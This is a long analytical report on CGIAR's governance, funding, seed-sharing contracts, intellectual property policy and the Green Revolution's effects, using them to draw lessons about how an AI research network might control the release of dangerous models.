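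Among other donors, Switzerland promised $15.5 million for 2025 and Norway promised 264 million kroner for 2026 to 2028 at the Council's meeting in December 2025, according to CGIAR's *Chair's Summary, SC23* (2025). CGIAR also set up a working group to make pooled funding more attractive. *Working Group on Incentives for Portfolio Funding (W1/2)* (Mendes, 2025) attributes the weak appeal of pooled funding to "systemic issues". By May 2026, staff were looking for new sources of income in what CGIAR's *Update on Funding, Donor Relations, and Business Development* (2026) called a "challenging global funding landscape".

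Earmarking makes cuts like these harder to manage. When a project's donor leaves, the project loses that donor's money, however important the work is. The central bodies can replace the money only from their small pool or by taking it from something else.

In June 2026, the Council unanimously adopted another set of governance rules (CGIAR, *SC24 Chair’s Summary*, 2026). One CGIAR had put central board members on the centres' boards. The new rules instead put the chair of every centre's board on the central board, along with six independent members, whom the central board now appoints itself.

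CGIAR announced a board with 12 centre chairs. The Landscape Alliance, which the two forestry centres formed, had not yet taken its seat, and the Council urged it to do so. According to CGIAR, Hailemariam Dessalegn, a former prime minister of Ethiopia, became the board's chair in August. In a CGIAR cover paper (2026), the network's leaders put off several difficult questions until the new board had settled in. These included who should be accountable for what and how two overlapping audit committees should divide their work.

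Cary Fowler and Shaun Coffey want to go much further. They lead the Food Security Leadership Council in the United States and the Crawford Fund in Australia, two organisations that promote agricultural research, and they have supported CGIAR for decades. In the same month as the reform, they described its governance as top-heavy, expensive and complicated. They would shrink the central organisation, based in southern France, to a small team spread across the centres. This team would still divide up common funds, deal with new donors and coordinate data and genetic resources, but the centres would lead most joint research. In their view, the centres fail to cooperate because their culture and incentives reward competition, so changing the formal structure won't help.

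Fowler and Coffey also asked donors to give at least 75% of their regular contributions as general support, either to CGIAR or to individual centres. This would free scientists from a lot of grant administration. But general support paid directly to a centre gives the central board no more influence than an earmarked grant does. If most donors chose that option, the centres would become more independent of both their donors and CGIAR. That is probably good for plant breeding, but it would be a poor way to run a network that might produce something dangerous.

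### Who could stop a dangerous project

Imagine an AI research network with CGIAR's current rules. One of its centres has used a donor's grant to train a model that can help people attack computer networks, and the centre's director wants to publish the weights. Several people could try to prevent this:

| Who | What they could do | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| The centre's director and board | Cancel the project or keep the model private | They may want the credit for releasing it |
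| The donor paying for the project | Put conditions in the grant or stop paying | The donor wanted the project, and the centre may find another donor |
| The host government | Threaten the centre's legal status, tax exemptions or land | This would endanger all the centre's work |
| The central board | Demand changes, withhold pooled money or move to expel the centre | It has to negotiate first and can't restrict outside funding |
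| The Council of donors and developing countries | Refuse pooled money for the project or the centre | It doesn't control grants made outside the pool |

The centre's own leaders are the only people on this list who can simply decide not to publish. CGIAR's *Charter of the CGIAR System Organization* (2026) requires centres to comply with the central board's resolutions, so the board could pass one against the release. But the board's listed functions, such as strategy, budgets, audits and risk management, include no explicit power to halt research or refuse a release. A centre could argue that the board had exceeded its authority, and the board could reply that the release falls under risk management.

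Even if the board won that argument, it would have to consult the centre's board, allow reasonable time for a remedy and then go through a dispute procedure before imposing a penalty. The toughest penalty, ending the centre's membership, requires the agreement of two-thirds of the other centres. An expelled centre would keep its staff, outside grants and model. A centre can also leave voluntarily with a year's notice.

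Getting the board to act at all could be difficult. The charter counts 15 centres, because it lists the members of two alliances separately, and each centre carries one vote. With six independent members, that makes 21 votes. The board tries to reach a consensus first, but if it holds a vote, a decision needs three-quarters of all potential votes:

0.75 × 21 = 15.75, so 16 votes

Any six votes can therefore block a decision. Six centres worried about setting a precedent for their own projects could prevent the board from acting against a seventh, even if all the independent members wanted it to act.

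The effect of this three-quarters requirement depends on what happens when the board can't agree. Under CGIAR's rules, a centre can go ahead unless somebody stops it, so the requirement makes a release harder to stop. An AI network could copy CGIAR's board and voting rules but make centres get the board's permission first. The same requirement would then make a release harder to approve, so the network could be much more cautious.

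CGIAR's members could also agree on a binding policy before a dangerous case came up, since centres must follow the network's common policies. That would be better than improvising a resolution during a dispute. But the centres help to approve those policies, and agreement can be slow. According to CGIAR, every party to the integration agreement had to approve even a framework for making common rules, which was due to take effect in January 2026.

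Control over funding is more useful for stopping the training of a frontier model than for stopping its release. Training is very expensive, so a board that controlled the budget or the computers could end a project by withholding them. The Council already has some of this power, because it approves the programmes that pooled money supports. Publishing a finished model costs almost nothing, and withholding the next year's funding would not recover the weights. A network that relied on its budget for safety would therefore have to notice the danger before training finished, but Morrow Sodali's interviews suggest that CGIAR's central staff often lacked much more basic information about the centres.

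Having many separate decision-makers creates another risk. Suppose each of 13 centre boards had a dangerous model and a 2% chance of wrongly deciding that it was safe to publish. If their mistakes were independent, the chance that at least one would publish is:

1 − 0.98¹³ ≈ 23%

This shows how quickly a small risk of error can grow when any one of several boards can make an irreversible decision for everybody. It isn't a forecast, because real boards would share advisers and learn from one another, and most would never have a dangerous model.

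CGIAR's purpose was to get better crops to farmers, so it had little reason to set up a central office that could block their release, and the lack of one isn't evidence of bad design.

### The case for leaving the centres alone

CGIAR's supporters can fairly reply that the network worked in large part because its centres were independent. A potato breeder in Peru knows more about potatoes than a central board does. One Council member told Morrow Sodali that central board members couldn't possibly understand the science at every centre. One CGIAR still gave central board members a majority on the centres' boards, and the centres ended up with shorter meetings and fewer specialist committees. An AI network could make the same mistake, because researchers who work with a model every day may notice a danger that a distant board would miss.

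Independence also helped to keep donors paying. Governments often want to choose a project, receive reports on it and explain to their taxpayers what it achieved. If CGIAR had insisted on pooling everything, and donors had responded by cutting their contributions from 100 dollars to 60, the central bodies would have controlled 60 dollars instead of 20, but the network would have had 40% less to spend on research. That trade might be worthwhile for a laboratory building frontier models, but it would be a waste for a project like AgriLLM, because there is so little danger to control.

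This is a strong argument for letting centres choose their own research, but a weaker one for letting each centre decide alone what to release. A centre could choose its projects, hire its scientists and raise its own money, but still need outside permission to publish the weights of a highly capable model. Some donors might dislike the permission requirement, but it would affect far fewer projects than a rule that all money must be pooled.

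A strong central body could make a mistake that affects everyone, or serve the interests of its largest donors. Many people at the centres suspected One CGIAR of serving its largest donors. The Green Climate Fund, which Morrow Sodali compared with CGIAR, tries to deal with this problem by balancing developed and developing countries on its board. An AI centre could do something similar without giving each country or laboratory the right to act alone.

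Such powers would be much easier to set up at the beginning. To change its charter, CGIAR needs the approval of its central board, its Council and two-thirds of its centres, so many of the people who would lose power have to agree to the change. By 2019, the centres had decades of experience, loyal donors and legal agreements with their hosts, and they used all of these to resist a common board. EFAI has no centres like that yet, and its founders could write central control over releases into its rules before it opens in 2027. RAISE is closer to CGIAR because it connects research groups that already have their own employers and funders. Its coordinators could attach conditions to the grants and computing time they hand out, but would have little say over work that others fund.

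## How CGIAR shares crop genetic material

CGIAR centres can choose their own research, but they follow common rules when they send out germplasm, meaning the seeds, cuttings and other living plant material that carry the genes breeders work with. Since 2007, the centres have shared it under a fixed contract, the Standard Material Transfer Agreement (SMTA). In a 2025 report, CGIAR counted almost 6.1 million samples sent under more than 64,000 of these contracts. About 80% of the samples went to developing countries and to countries moving towards a market economy.

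Most of the samples were improved lines from the centres' breeding programmes. The rest came from their genebanks, which preserve traditional varieties, wild relatives and old breeding lines as seed, plantlets in test tubes or plants in fields.

### From a genebank to a farmer's field

Suppose a wheat breeder at a public research institute in Kenya wants a line that resists a fungal disease. She finds a promising one in the catalogue of CIMMYT, CGIAR's maize and wheat centre in Mexico, and requests seed. The genebank's staff check that they have enough of it and that it still germinates. If both are true, they "can and must" share it as soon as possible under CGIAR's operating principle. CGIAR's genebanks hold about 724,000 accessions (distinct samples) that people can legally request, and about 643,000 of them were ready to send when CGIAR wrote its report.

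The seed must meet Kenya's plant health rules before it leaves Mexico. Kumar, Cuervo and colleagues (2021) describe the usual steps in *Phytosanitary Interventions for Safe Global Germplasm Exchange*. The importing country's authorities issue a permit that lists their conditions. The centre's health unit tests the seed and treats it if necessary. The exporting country's authorities then certify that the seed meets the conditions, and the health unit adds a statement of the seed's origin and test results.

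The breeder accepts the SMTA by signing it or, if the provider allows it, by ticking a box online. CIMMYT then sends her a packet of seed, usually only a few grams. Kenyan inspectors check the packet on arrival and may grow some of the seed in isolation before they hand it over.

A few grams of seed aren't enough to plant a farm, so the breeder multiplies the seed and grows it beside local varieties, usually in several places and over several seasons. If the line does well, her institute can propose it for release as a Kenyan variety. If it resists the disease but farmers dislike the grain, she can cross it with a variety they like and select among the offspring over some years. After the national authorities approve a variety, seed producers multiply it for farmers.

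CIMMYT can advise the breeder and supply more seed, but Kenyan institutions decide what Kenyan farmers get. CGIAR's partners used this freedom to release 934 new varieties in 65 countries between 2022 and 2024.

### The "open-source" practice

*Science in the System* (2024), a history of research at the centres, calls this an "open-source" approach. Countries could release a line directly from the international trials, which suited those with few breeders, or use it as a parent in their own breeding, which suited those with strong programmes. The centres got test results from climates they couldn't reproduce at home.

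The approach worked best for rice and wheat, which farmers often grew on fairly uniform irrigated land, and was harder to apply to maize. In the 1970s, CIMMYT's breeders turned their collection of Latin American landraces (varieties that farmers had developed over generations) into 28 populations with different colours, textures and growing seasons. Scientists grew them at dozens of sites around the world. At six of the sites, they also compared 250 plant families from each population to choose the best for further breeding.

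The trials gave national scientists access to a wide range of tropical maize, but the breeding was slow. CIMMYT had to wait two years for results from both hemispheres, some populations didn't suit the places where they were tried, and many countries couldn't run precise field trials. *Science in the System* judges the trials good for exchanging material but inefficient for improving it.

CIMMYT's maize programme at first bred only open-pollinated varieties, whose seed farmers can save and replant. Hybrid maize often yields more, but farmers have to buy new seed every year to keep that advantage, so companies can make money from it. CIMMYT gave up some potential yield in exchange for seed that farmers could keep reproducing themselves.

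### Germplasm health units

Seed can carry insects, fungi and viruses into countries that have never had them. Kumar and colleagues, who come mostly from the centres, cite recent examples of pests crossing borders, including a maize virus from East Asia that caused an epidemic in East Africa and wheat blast, a South American fungal disease that reached Bangladesh and Zambia. CGIAR's genebanks are an obvious risk because they bring plants together from all over the world and then send them out again.

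In the early years, the centres depended on whatever quarantine services they could find. IITA, the centre for tropical agriculture in Nigeria, brought in cassava from outside Africa through a quarantine station in the Netherlands. A CGIAR study in 1989 recommended standard procedures. In 1993 six centres set up independent health units, and the other centres followed. The units now routinely check for about 320 pests and diseases, as well as any others named on an import permit.

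In 2024, the units tested about 370,000 samples and rejected 8.1%. Contamination was most common in plants processed for conservation, many of which came straight from collecting trips. Among samples prepared for export, 3.6% of those from genebanks and 2.0% of those from breeding programmes were contaminated. Staff replaced these roughly 3,300 samples with clean ones.

Chemicals or heat can clean most seed fairly easily. Crops grown from cuttings or tubers are much harder to clean, because viruses pass from one generation to the next inside the plant. Producing virus-free cassava takes six to twelve months, and yam usually takes one to two years. The methods for banana succeed only about 70% of the time.

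This work is expensive, but it probably pays for itself. *Exchanging Crop Diversity Safely, the CGIAR Way* (Crop Trust, 2023) reports that the health unit at the International Rice Research Institute (IRRI) contributed between $5.9 million and $62 million in net benefits by supplying clean rice seed to Bangladesh over 20 years. The wide range makes this a very rough estimate, and the Crop Trust has an interest in showing that genebanks do good because it raises money for them.

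The health units make "go/no-go" decisions on shipments, which makes them the closest thing CGIAR has to a release authority, a body entitled to decide whether a research product may be distributed. They have also stopped shipments of an entire crop. After scientists discovered in the 1990s that some bananas carry the DNA of a virus in their own genome, the centres halted their distribution of bananas, because a plant could test clean and later start producing infectious virus, especially after laboratory propagation or crossing.

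The centres, which had first shared bananas freely and then stopped, resumed sharing them with conditions as they learned more about the danger. The plant protection body for Africa agreed to let bananas move within the continent if they tested free of active virus, even if they might carry the hidden DNA. IITA now sends them to recipients who have given informed consent. Researchers also developed genetic markers to identify the plants whose hidden virus could become active. These measures address a danger to other bananas, and the health units have no comparable procedure for judging the person who requests a plant.

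### From common heritage to a shared contract

For most of the twentieth century, international law treated crop diversity as the common heritage of humankind. A breeder could collect a landrace in one country and use it in another without any obligation to anyone. This became harder to defend in the 1980s, as patents and similar rights spread through agriculture. A company could take a landrace that farmers had developed over centuries, breed from it and claim exclusive rights over the result.

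The 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity recognised each country's sovereign rights over its own genetic resources. A country could now require anyone who wanted samples to get its consent and negotiate terms first. Negotiating is manageable for a medicinal plant that grows in one forest, but a modern wheat variety may have ancestors from dozens of countries, and no public breeder has the resources to negotiate with them all.

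In 1994, governments also signed the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, known as TRIPS, which required member countries to protect new plant varieties by law. CGIAR's genebanks held seed from almost everywhere at a time when TRIPS was expanding private ownership of new crops and another agreement was making crop genes national property.

That year the centres signed agreements with the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) that placed their genebank collections in trust for the international community. The centres agreed to look after the seed and share it. They also agreed not to claim ownership of it or seek intellectual property rights over it, and to require the same of recipients.

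FAO's member countries adopted a broader solution, the International Treaty on Plant Genetic Resources for Food and Agriculture, in 2001. It took effect in 2004 and now has 155 members, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–29 November 2025* (2025). The members use their sovereign rights to share material through a "multilateral system", which covers 35 groups of related food crops and 29 forage species. Eleven CGIAR centres brought their collections under the treaty in 2006.

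In 2006 the treaty's members also agreed on the Standard Material Transfer Agreement (SMTA), a single contract for everybody, so breeders no longer had to negotiate separately with every country whose plants they wanted. The seed was still free or nearly free, but recipients now took on obligations.

### What a recipient agrees to

The *Standard Material Transfer Agreement*, in the copy from the German genebank IPK, allows recipients to use the material only for research, breeding and training for food and agriculture. It prohibits chemical, pharmaceutical and other industrial uses outside food and animal feed.

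Recipients also promise not to claim intellectual property or other rights that would limit access to the material, or to its genetic parts or components, "in the form received". A company therefore can't patent the seed it receives and stop the genebank from sharing it, but it may be able to claim rights over a new variety it breeds from that seed. The wording leaves open how much a breeder must change a plant, or one of its genes, before it counts as something new.

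Anyone who passes on the original material must use another SMTA and notify the treaty's governing body. The same terms therefore apply to each new recipient, as they do under some software licences when code is shared. But after doing this, the person or organisation passing on the material has no further responsibility for what the next recipient does.

The rules are looser for breeding lines still under development. The developer can decide whether to share a line and can add conditions, including a price. The "can and must" principle for genebanks therefore doesn't require a centre to give away every experimental plant. A centre that considered a new line dangerous could withhold it, although the contract doesn't require it to check for danger.

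If a company lets others use its new variety freely for research and breeding, it owes nothing, though the contract encourages a voluntary contribution. If it restricts that use, for example with a patent, it must pay 0.77% of sales (1.1% less 30%). The money goes to a Benefit-sharing Fund for projects that conserve and use crop diversity.

For example, suppose a company breeds a wheat variety from a CGIAR line, stops other breeders from using it and sells $10 million of seed in a year. It owes:

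$10,000,000 × 1.1% × 70% = $77,000

The company could instead choose a scheme under which it pays 0.5% of all its wheat seed sales, whether or not a variety contains CGIAR material. If it also sold $20 million of other wheat seed, it would owe 0.5% of $30 million, or $150,000. This option is cheaper only if the restricted variety brings in more than about 65% of the company's wheat seed sales (0.5 ÷ 0.77). It also commits the company for ten years. Most companies with a varied catalogue would have little reason to choose it.

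Even the higher payment is modest, and a company can avoid it by leaving its variety open to other breeders. That is a sensible incentive if the aim is to keep genetic material available to breeders, but the payments raise little money. At the treaty's session in Lima in November 2025, Spain, speaking for the European countries, said that only 2% of contributions to the fund were mandatory payments from users.

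### No screening for harmful intent

These rules all deal with ownership, fairness or plant health. A malicious recipient would probably break the rule on permitted uses, but no rule requires a centre to check whether a recipient intends harm before sending seed. The provider also doesn't have to track individual accessions, and it gives no guarantee that the material is safe. The recipient is responsible for following its own country's quarantine and biosafety laws.

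FAO can enforce the contract on behalf of the treaty's members by demanding information and samples and by taking disputes to binding arbitration. These powers help if a company hides sales or claims rights it shouldn't have. But they apply after the seed has left, so they would be a poor way to prevent misuse.

Between 2019 and 2023, universities and advanced research institutes received 46% of the samples that CGIAR's genebanks sent outside the network, and national research organisations and genebanks received 34%. Companies received 9%, and farmers, their organisations and charities together received another 9%. The remaining 2% went to recipients that CGIAR labels as individuals, unknown and other users. A category for unknown recipients is acceptable in a system for sharing crop samples, but would hardly be acceptable in a security screening system.

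The wider treaty system is just as open. FAO's *Report on Implementation and Operations of the Multilateral System* (2025) recorded recipients in 189 countries, including many that haven't joined the treaty. The system's online contract service had 28,661 users, only about 9% of them organisations. Most of the recent growth came from members of the public signing up through a citizen science project, so the large number of individuals is not a concern.

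Volume alone does not explain the lack of screening. FAO counted an average of 17 contracts a day from all providers since 2007, and about 24,000 different recipients in total. A modest office could check that many recipients if governments thought it worthwhile.

Governments have shown little interest even in collecting more information about who receives which material. In Lima, Morocco proposed that the treaty's secretariat gather providers' reports on their contracts and share them confidentially with the governing body. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that Canada objected and the delegates deleted the proposal. Morocco was concerned with how the sharing system worked rather than with security, but the same records would be a starting point for any security check.

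This openness is reasonable for seed. A few grams of disease-resistant wheat give an attacker almost nothing, and the most likely harm from a shipment is an accidental infection, which the health units look for. The rules also do not limit how much land farmers may plant with one variety, although widespread planting of similar crops can create risks. The missing check on recipients would matter much more for model weights, which can be useful to an attacker as soon as they arrive.

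### The argument over intellectual property

CGIAR also had to decide whether its centres should claim exclusive rights over what they bred. A panel that reported in 1998 was deeply divided on this. Jefferson sorts its members' views into three positions, which he calls maximalist, adaptationist and rejectionist.

The maximalists expected biotechnology and genetically modified crops to feed the world, but only if strong intellectual property rights made the investment worthwhile. They wanted at least some centres to use patents widely and CGIAR to support stronger international rules. Jefferson thinks they probably included panel members from Monsanto and the seed trade, whose businesses stood to gain from such rules.

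The adaptationists regarded private rights in agricultural science as "a fact of life", welcome or not. They thought most of the centres' work could go on as before if the centres learned to handle other people's patents and used their own sparingly. They also warned that lawyers would cost money that CGIAR could otherwise spend on research.

The rejectionists thought CGIAR should spend its money only on technologies that companies neglected because the people who needed them were poor. They also wanted it to campaign against an expansion of TRIPS that would have required all WTO members to allow patents on inventions based on plants and animals. One of them, the agroecologist Miguel Altieri, feared that free exchange would give way to a monopoly held by whoever had the capital.

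CGIAR chose the adaptationist position. Its 1996 guidelines had already favoured putting results in the public domain, with exceptions where exclusive rights would help developing countries, and it adopted a similar formal policy in 2012. The policy left the centres a lot of freedom. IRRI and CIMMYT moved towards the maximalist position, while others continued to avoid claiming rights.

A 1992 CGIAR discussion paper noted that a centre might patent an invention to stop others from patenting it first and restricting access in developing countries. A centre could also trade patent rights with a company whose technology it needed. CGIAR's leaders agreed that the centres shouldn't seek patents to make money.

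Patenting by the centres brought neither much of the new income some people hoped for nor the wave of privatisation others feared. From 2012 to 2021, the centres filed 52 patent applications and seven applications to protect plant varieties. IRRI made 38 of the 59 filings. Only three of the patent applications had succeeded by 2022, and the totals count some inventions several times because they went through more than one patent office. Jefferson found no sign that patents had brought in much revenue or greatly changed the centres' research.

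Contracts with companies changed more. Over the same ten years, the centres signed 302 agreements granting limited exclusive use of a CGIAR product, 273 of them after 2016. Most were between CIMMYT and seed companies. A small company may be unwilling to pay for producing and advertising a new hybrid if its competitors can sell the same one. Exclusivity can therefore help get seed to farmers, but it also prevents other companies from selling the hybrid in the area the agreement covers.

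FAO accepted that these agreements fit the treaty because the centres design them to keep the plants available to other breeders. If the agreements work as described, they restrict sales of the finished seed more than scientific use of its genes. CGIAR's centres therefore sometimes withhold a product from some users, but they do it to attract commercial partners.

### Sequence data and the failure in Lima

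The SMTA applies to plant material, but breeders can now get some of what they need from data. Digital sequence information usually means an organism's DNA sequence stored on a computer, although governments haven't agreed on a definition. Suppose a genebank publishes the sequence of a landrace, and a company uses it to find a gene for disease resistance. The company then edits its own wheat to carry that gene and sells the seed. It never received seed from the genebank or accepted an SMTA, so it can argue that it owes nothing.

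Developing countries wanted the SMTA to require payments for using sequence data. Some developed countries replied that such data fell outside the treaty and that payments should be voluntary. African and Near Eastern countries went further and asked CGIAR's centres and other institutions to publish sequences only with the explicit consent of the country that provided the plant. Requiring consent would protect the provider's bargaining position but slow the open research that the centres exist to support.

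Negotiators had been trying to reform the system since 2013. Apart from sequence data, they disagreed about how many crops it should cover and how companies should pay. Developed countries wanted to add crops, but developing countries wanted to see money from the existing ones first. Many developing countries preferred a subscription that every user would pay, while many developed countries wanted to keep the option of paying for individual products. FAO's *Draft Package of Measures to Enhance the Functioning of the Multilateral System* (2025) still had brackets around the text on sequence data and payment options, a sign that the working group hadn't agreed on them.

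On the last evening in Lima, the Swiss chair, Alwin Kopše, proposed a compromise: members would adopt a revised SMTA at once but leave the payment rates and the longer list of crops until their next session. An advisory group would study how to share the benefits of sequence data. Most of the developed countries that spoke supported the plan. Developing countries from Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Near East opposed it because it kept the option of paying for individual products and did not require payment for sequence data.

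The way he presented the proposal didn't help, because delegates received a complicated legal text late in the day, in English only, after several days of talks behind closed doors. In *Seed Treaty*, written for the campaign group Third World Network, Ramakrishnan and Fernandez Pradel (2025) reported that the proposal clearly favoured developed countries. Bhutan's National Biodiversity Centre described wider fears that the new contract would weaken countries' rights over their seeds, allow "biopiracy" (taking genetic resources without permission or fair reward) and favour large agribusinesses over small farmers.

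The treaty's members decide by consensus, so the reform failed and the 2006 contract stayed in place. The governing body only noted the chair's proposal in its report. After twelve years and fourteen working group meetings, a company could still use published sequence data without a clear duty to pay under the treaty. Seed breeding is slow enough for a sharing system to survive such a delay. If an AI centre's members needed unanimous agreement to change its release rules, several generations of models could appear before the members closed a known gap in those rules.

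## What the Green Revolution achieved and what it did not intend

The wheat and rice varieties that started the Green Revolution were "semi-dwarf", or unusually short. Tall traditional varieties can fall over under the weight of their grain when heavily fertilised. The semi-dwarf plants had stiff stems that stayed upright, and they put more of their energy into grain. With enough water and fertiliser, they produced far more food than the varieties they replaced.

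The first Green Revolution crop varieties came from a Rockefeller Foundation programme in Mexico and from IRRI in the Philippines, a few years before donors founded CGIAR. Much of the evidence is therefore about international research centres that shared their seed, whether or not they belonged to CGIAR at the time.

### Higher yields

It is hard to tell how much of the growth in harvests came from the seed, because a country that adopted new varieties quickly may also have been building roads and schools. In *Two Blades of Grass*, Gollin, Hansen and Wingender (2021) separated the effect of the seed from these other changes by using the dates on which the centres first released a high-yielding variety of each crop. These were 1965 for wheat, 1966 for rice and maize, 1983 for sorghum, 1984 for cassava and 1990 for yam. The last three came later largely because breeders in rich countries had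 already spent decades on wheat, rice and maize. The centres offered each variety to every country at almost the same time, so the timing had little to do with how well each country was doing.

The three economists then compared crops within the same country and year, across 90 developing countries. A drought or a new road affects all of a country's crops, so it doesn't distort the comparison. Some minor crops, such as quinoa, buckwheat and taro, never got high-yielding varieties and served as controls. Before the first high-yielding varieties of a crop were released, its yields followed the same trend as those of the controls. Relative to the controls, its yields were 9% higher ten years after the release and 75% higher after forty. The gain built up slowly because farmers took time to switch and because breeders kept releasing better varieties.

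A country's total gain depended on what it already grew. On average, yields of improved cereals rose about 1.3% a year faster than those of other crops, and yields of improved root crops about 0.9% faster. At those rates, the new varieties would have raised rice yields by about 77% and cassava yields by about 26% by 2010. Take one country whose harvest in the early 1960s was 80% rice and 20% cassava by value, and another with the opposite mix:

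0.8 × 77% + 0.2 × 26% ≈ 67%

0.2 × 77% + 0.8 × 26% ≈ 36%

Gollin and colleagues estimated, based on the crops each country actually grew, that the new varieties raised food crop yields by 44% in the average country between 1965 and 2010. The full effect was probably larger, because the estimate assumes that farmers didn't move land or labour between crops, and they did move some to the improved ones.

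The figure covers the seed as farmers used it, including the extra fertiliser they gave to varieties that responded well to it, so it does not isolate the effect of the seed itself.

The study also contains one of the best arguments for pooling research. Around 1960, India's national rice programme seems to have made no more than a few dozen crosses between varieties each year, whereas IRRI's breeders averaged more than 2,500 in the institute's early years.

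### Incomes

The estimates for income are much larger and much less certain. Gollin and colleagues calculated that if the Green Revolution had started ten years later, income per person in the developing world would have been 17%, or $1,273, lower in 2010. In today's least developed countries, it would have been $392 lower. They modelled a delay because companies or national programmes would probably have bred similar varieties eventually. In their model, income per person would have been about half its actual level if nobody had ever bred them, but they describe that scenario as somewhat implausible.

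In their account, higher yields allowed people to leave farming for more productive work. Families also had fewer children, and the resulting rise in the working-age share of the population accounted for about a fifth of the gain in income. If the Green Revolution had come ten years later, the developing world would have had 223 million more people in 2010.

A second estimate comes from a study in the journal *World Development* of crop technology related to CGIAR from 1961 to 2020. According to CGIAR's *New report*, farmers were using this technology on at least 221 million hectares by 2020, and the gains were worth $47 billion a year. CIMMYT reports that the technology spread to at least 92 countries and produced $1,334 billion in benefits over the whole period. That total averages about $22 billion a year, so the $47 billion presumably describes recent years. JIRCAS, a Japanese agricultural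 research institute, puts the return at about $10 for every dollar invested.

These numbers are large, but Gollin and colleagues credit the centres with far more, about $5 trillion of added output in the developing world in 2010 alone. That is roughly a hundred times $47 billion. Part of the gap arises because the $5 trillion includes growth in the whole economy and is adjusted for the lower cost of living in poor countries, which raises the dollar figure. These accounting differences probably don't explain the whole gap.

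A study with a similar design, cited by von der Goltz and colleagues, also provides direct evidence against the larger figure. It found no evidence that the new varieties raised national income, and found that they helped farming but shrank manufacturing, the opposite of what Gollin and colleagues' explanation requires. The gain in yields and the large return on the money spent are well established, but it is much less certain that the new seed made countries 17% richer.

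### Fewer infant deaths

The gain in child survival may be the most important one. von der Goltz, Dar and colleagues (2020), in *Health Impacts of the Green Revolution*, studied about 600,000 children born between 1961 and 2000 in 21,604 rural places across 37 countries. Nobody had recorded how much modern seed each village used, so they estimated it from the crops grown nearby and the national uptake of modern varieties of each crop. Suppose a district planted 60% of its land with rice and 40% with sorghum, at a time when modern varieties covered half of the country's rice land and a tenth of its sorghum land:

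0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 10% = 34%

They then looked at whether infant deaths fell faster where this figure rose faster. They estimate that modern varieties cut infant mortality by 2.4 to 5.3 percentage points. Infant mortality across the sample fell from 18% in the early 1960s to 8% in the late 1990s, so modern varieties would account for between a quarter and a half of the improvement. The result held when they compared only siblings, and when they allowed for mothers' education and access to health care. UC San Diego's *Green Revolution Saved Over 100 Million Infant Lives in Developing World* puts the effect at 3 to 6 million infant deaths avoided each year by 2000.

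The uptake figures are based partly on expert opinion, and the local estimates would be wrong wherever a village differed a lot from the rest of its country. But a separate study of Indian districts, using another method, reached a similar result. The benefit was also larger in poorer households, which matters for the argument over who gained.

### Seed that suited some places better than others

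*Inappropriate Technology* (Moscona and Sastry, 2022) uses crop pests and diseases to quantify Acemoglu's concern about technology that doesn't suit poor countries. The western corn rootworm attacks maize in the United States but is absent from Kenya, where the maize stalk borer damages the crop instead. Biotechnology companies have put great effort into resisting the rootworm and almost none into resisting the stalk borer, so their genetically modified maize often works badly in sub-Saharan Africa.

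For each crop, Moscona and Sastry measured how far any two countries differ in the pests and diseases that attack it. The typical difference reduced the transfer of new plant varieties between countries by 30%. They estimate that the mismatch lowers farm productivity worldwide by 40% to 50%, with the losses concentrated in Asia and Africa. The productivity estimate comes from a model that compares the real world with one in which researchers know as much about every country's pests as about those of the leading research countries. No realistic research budget could achieve that, so the estimate indicates the size of the problem more than how much of the loss such a budget could recover.

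The Green Revolution was an attempt to fix this by putting research centres in the tropics, and it only partly worked. Between 1960 and 1980, countries adopted far less of a crop's new seed if their pests differed from those around the centre that bred it. Conditions at a centre in Mexico or the Philippines were more like Africa's than those at a laboratory in Iowa, but they were sometimes still too different for the seed to suit African farms.

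Maize was again the hardest case, because most of it in the tropics depends on rain and grows at many altitudes. In 1967, CIMMYT helped start a project to raise yields in the Mexican highlands. According to *Science in the System*, its scientists couldn't find a single improved variety that did better than the ones local farmers had developed for their own fields, although researchers had been working on maize in Mexico for more than two decades.

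CIMMYT responded by breeding maize for harsh conditions. Its scientists began selecting maize under controlled drought in the 1970s and screening it for tolerance of poor soil in 1987. These methods became standard practice at the centre only after 2000, when it turned its attention to Africa, about a quarter of a century after the drought work began.

### Uniform rice and the brown planthopper

The brown planthopper is an insect about three millimetres long that sucks sap from rice plants. In large numbers it causes "hopperburn", in which whole fields turn yellow, then brown, and die. Farmers in tropical Asia had hardly noticed it before the Green Revolution. Thorburn (2015), in *The Rise and Demise of Integrated Pest Management in Rice in Indonesia*, notes that the two main international textbooks on Asian rice pests from the 1960s didn't include a picture of it.

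By the mid-1970s planthoppers were destroying crops in Indonesia, southern India and Sri Lanka. The new rice was unusually uniform. Virtually all the semi-dwarf varieties carried the same dwarfing gene from one Taiwanese variety, and three quarters of Indonesia's high-yielding varieties descended from a single maternal parent. When farmers plant similar rice over a huge area, an insect that can feed in one field can feed in the next. Heavy fertiliser and close planting also produced the dense growth in which planthoppers thrive.

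IRRI responded by releasing rice varieties resistant to planthoppers in 1975 and 1976. Farmers adopted them quickly, and the resistance lasted one or two seasons. By 1977, planthoppers that could feed on these varieties had appeared in several countries. IRRI and Indonesian breeders produced more resistant varieties, and the problem subsided for several years. In 1985 and 1986, the resistance of a family of related varieties failed, and planthoppers destroyed an estimated 275,000 hectares of Indonesian rice in two seasons.

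*Virulence Adaptation by Rice Planthoppers and Leafhoppers to Resistance Genes and Loci* (Horgan, 2024) reviews several hundred documents on how these insects adapt to rice varieties bred to resist them. Resistant varieties gave temporary protection, but the insects repeatedly overcame it, and planthoppers can do so in as little as two years. In the Solomon Islands, 60% of one resistant variety's crop had hopperburn two years after the variety was introduced.

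### How pesticides made the outbreaks worse

Researchers at first blamed the outbreaks on the new varieties and fertiliser. Horgan writes that most specialists now think overuse of pesticides ultimately caused many of them.

Insecticide can increase planthopper numbers because females lay their eggs inside the leaf sheaths of the rice plant, where the spray can't reach. The spray kills many of the spiders and bugs that eat planthoppers and their eggs, so the eggs hatch into a field with few predators.

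A planthopper completes its life cycle in about 22 days, and a female lays 200 to 400 eggs. If she lays 300 and predators and other dangers kill all but two of the young, the population stays level. If spraying has removed the predators and 30 survive, half of them female, the number of females grows fifteenfold each generation. After three generations, or 66 days, one female would have 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 female descendants. Real populations run out of rice long before they can sustain this growth, which is roughly what happens in an outbreak. Spraying also speeds up the planthoppers' adaptation to resistant varieties, because many more of them survive to breed.

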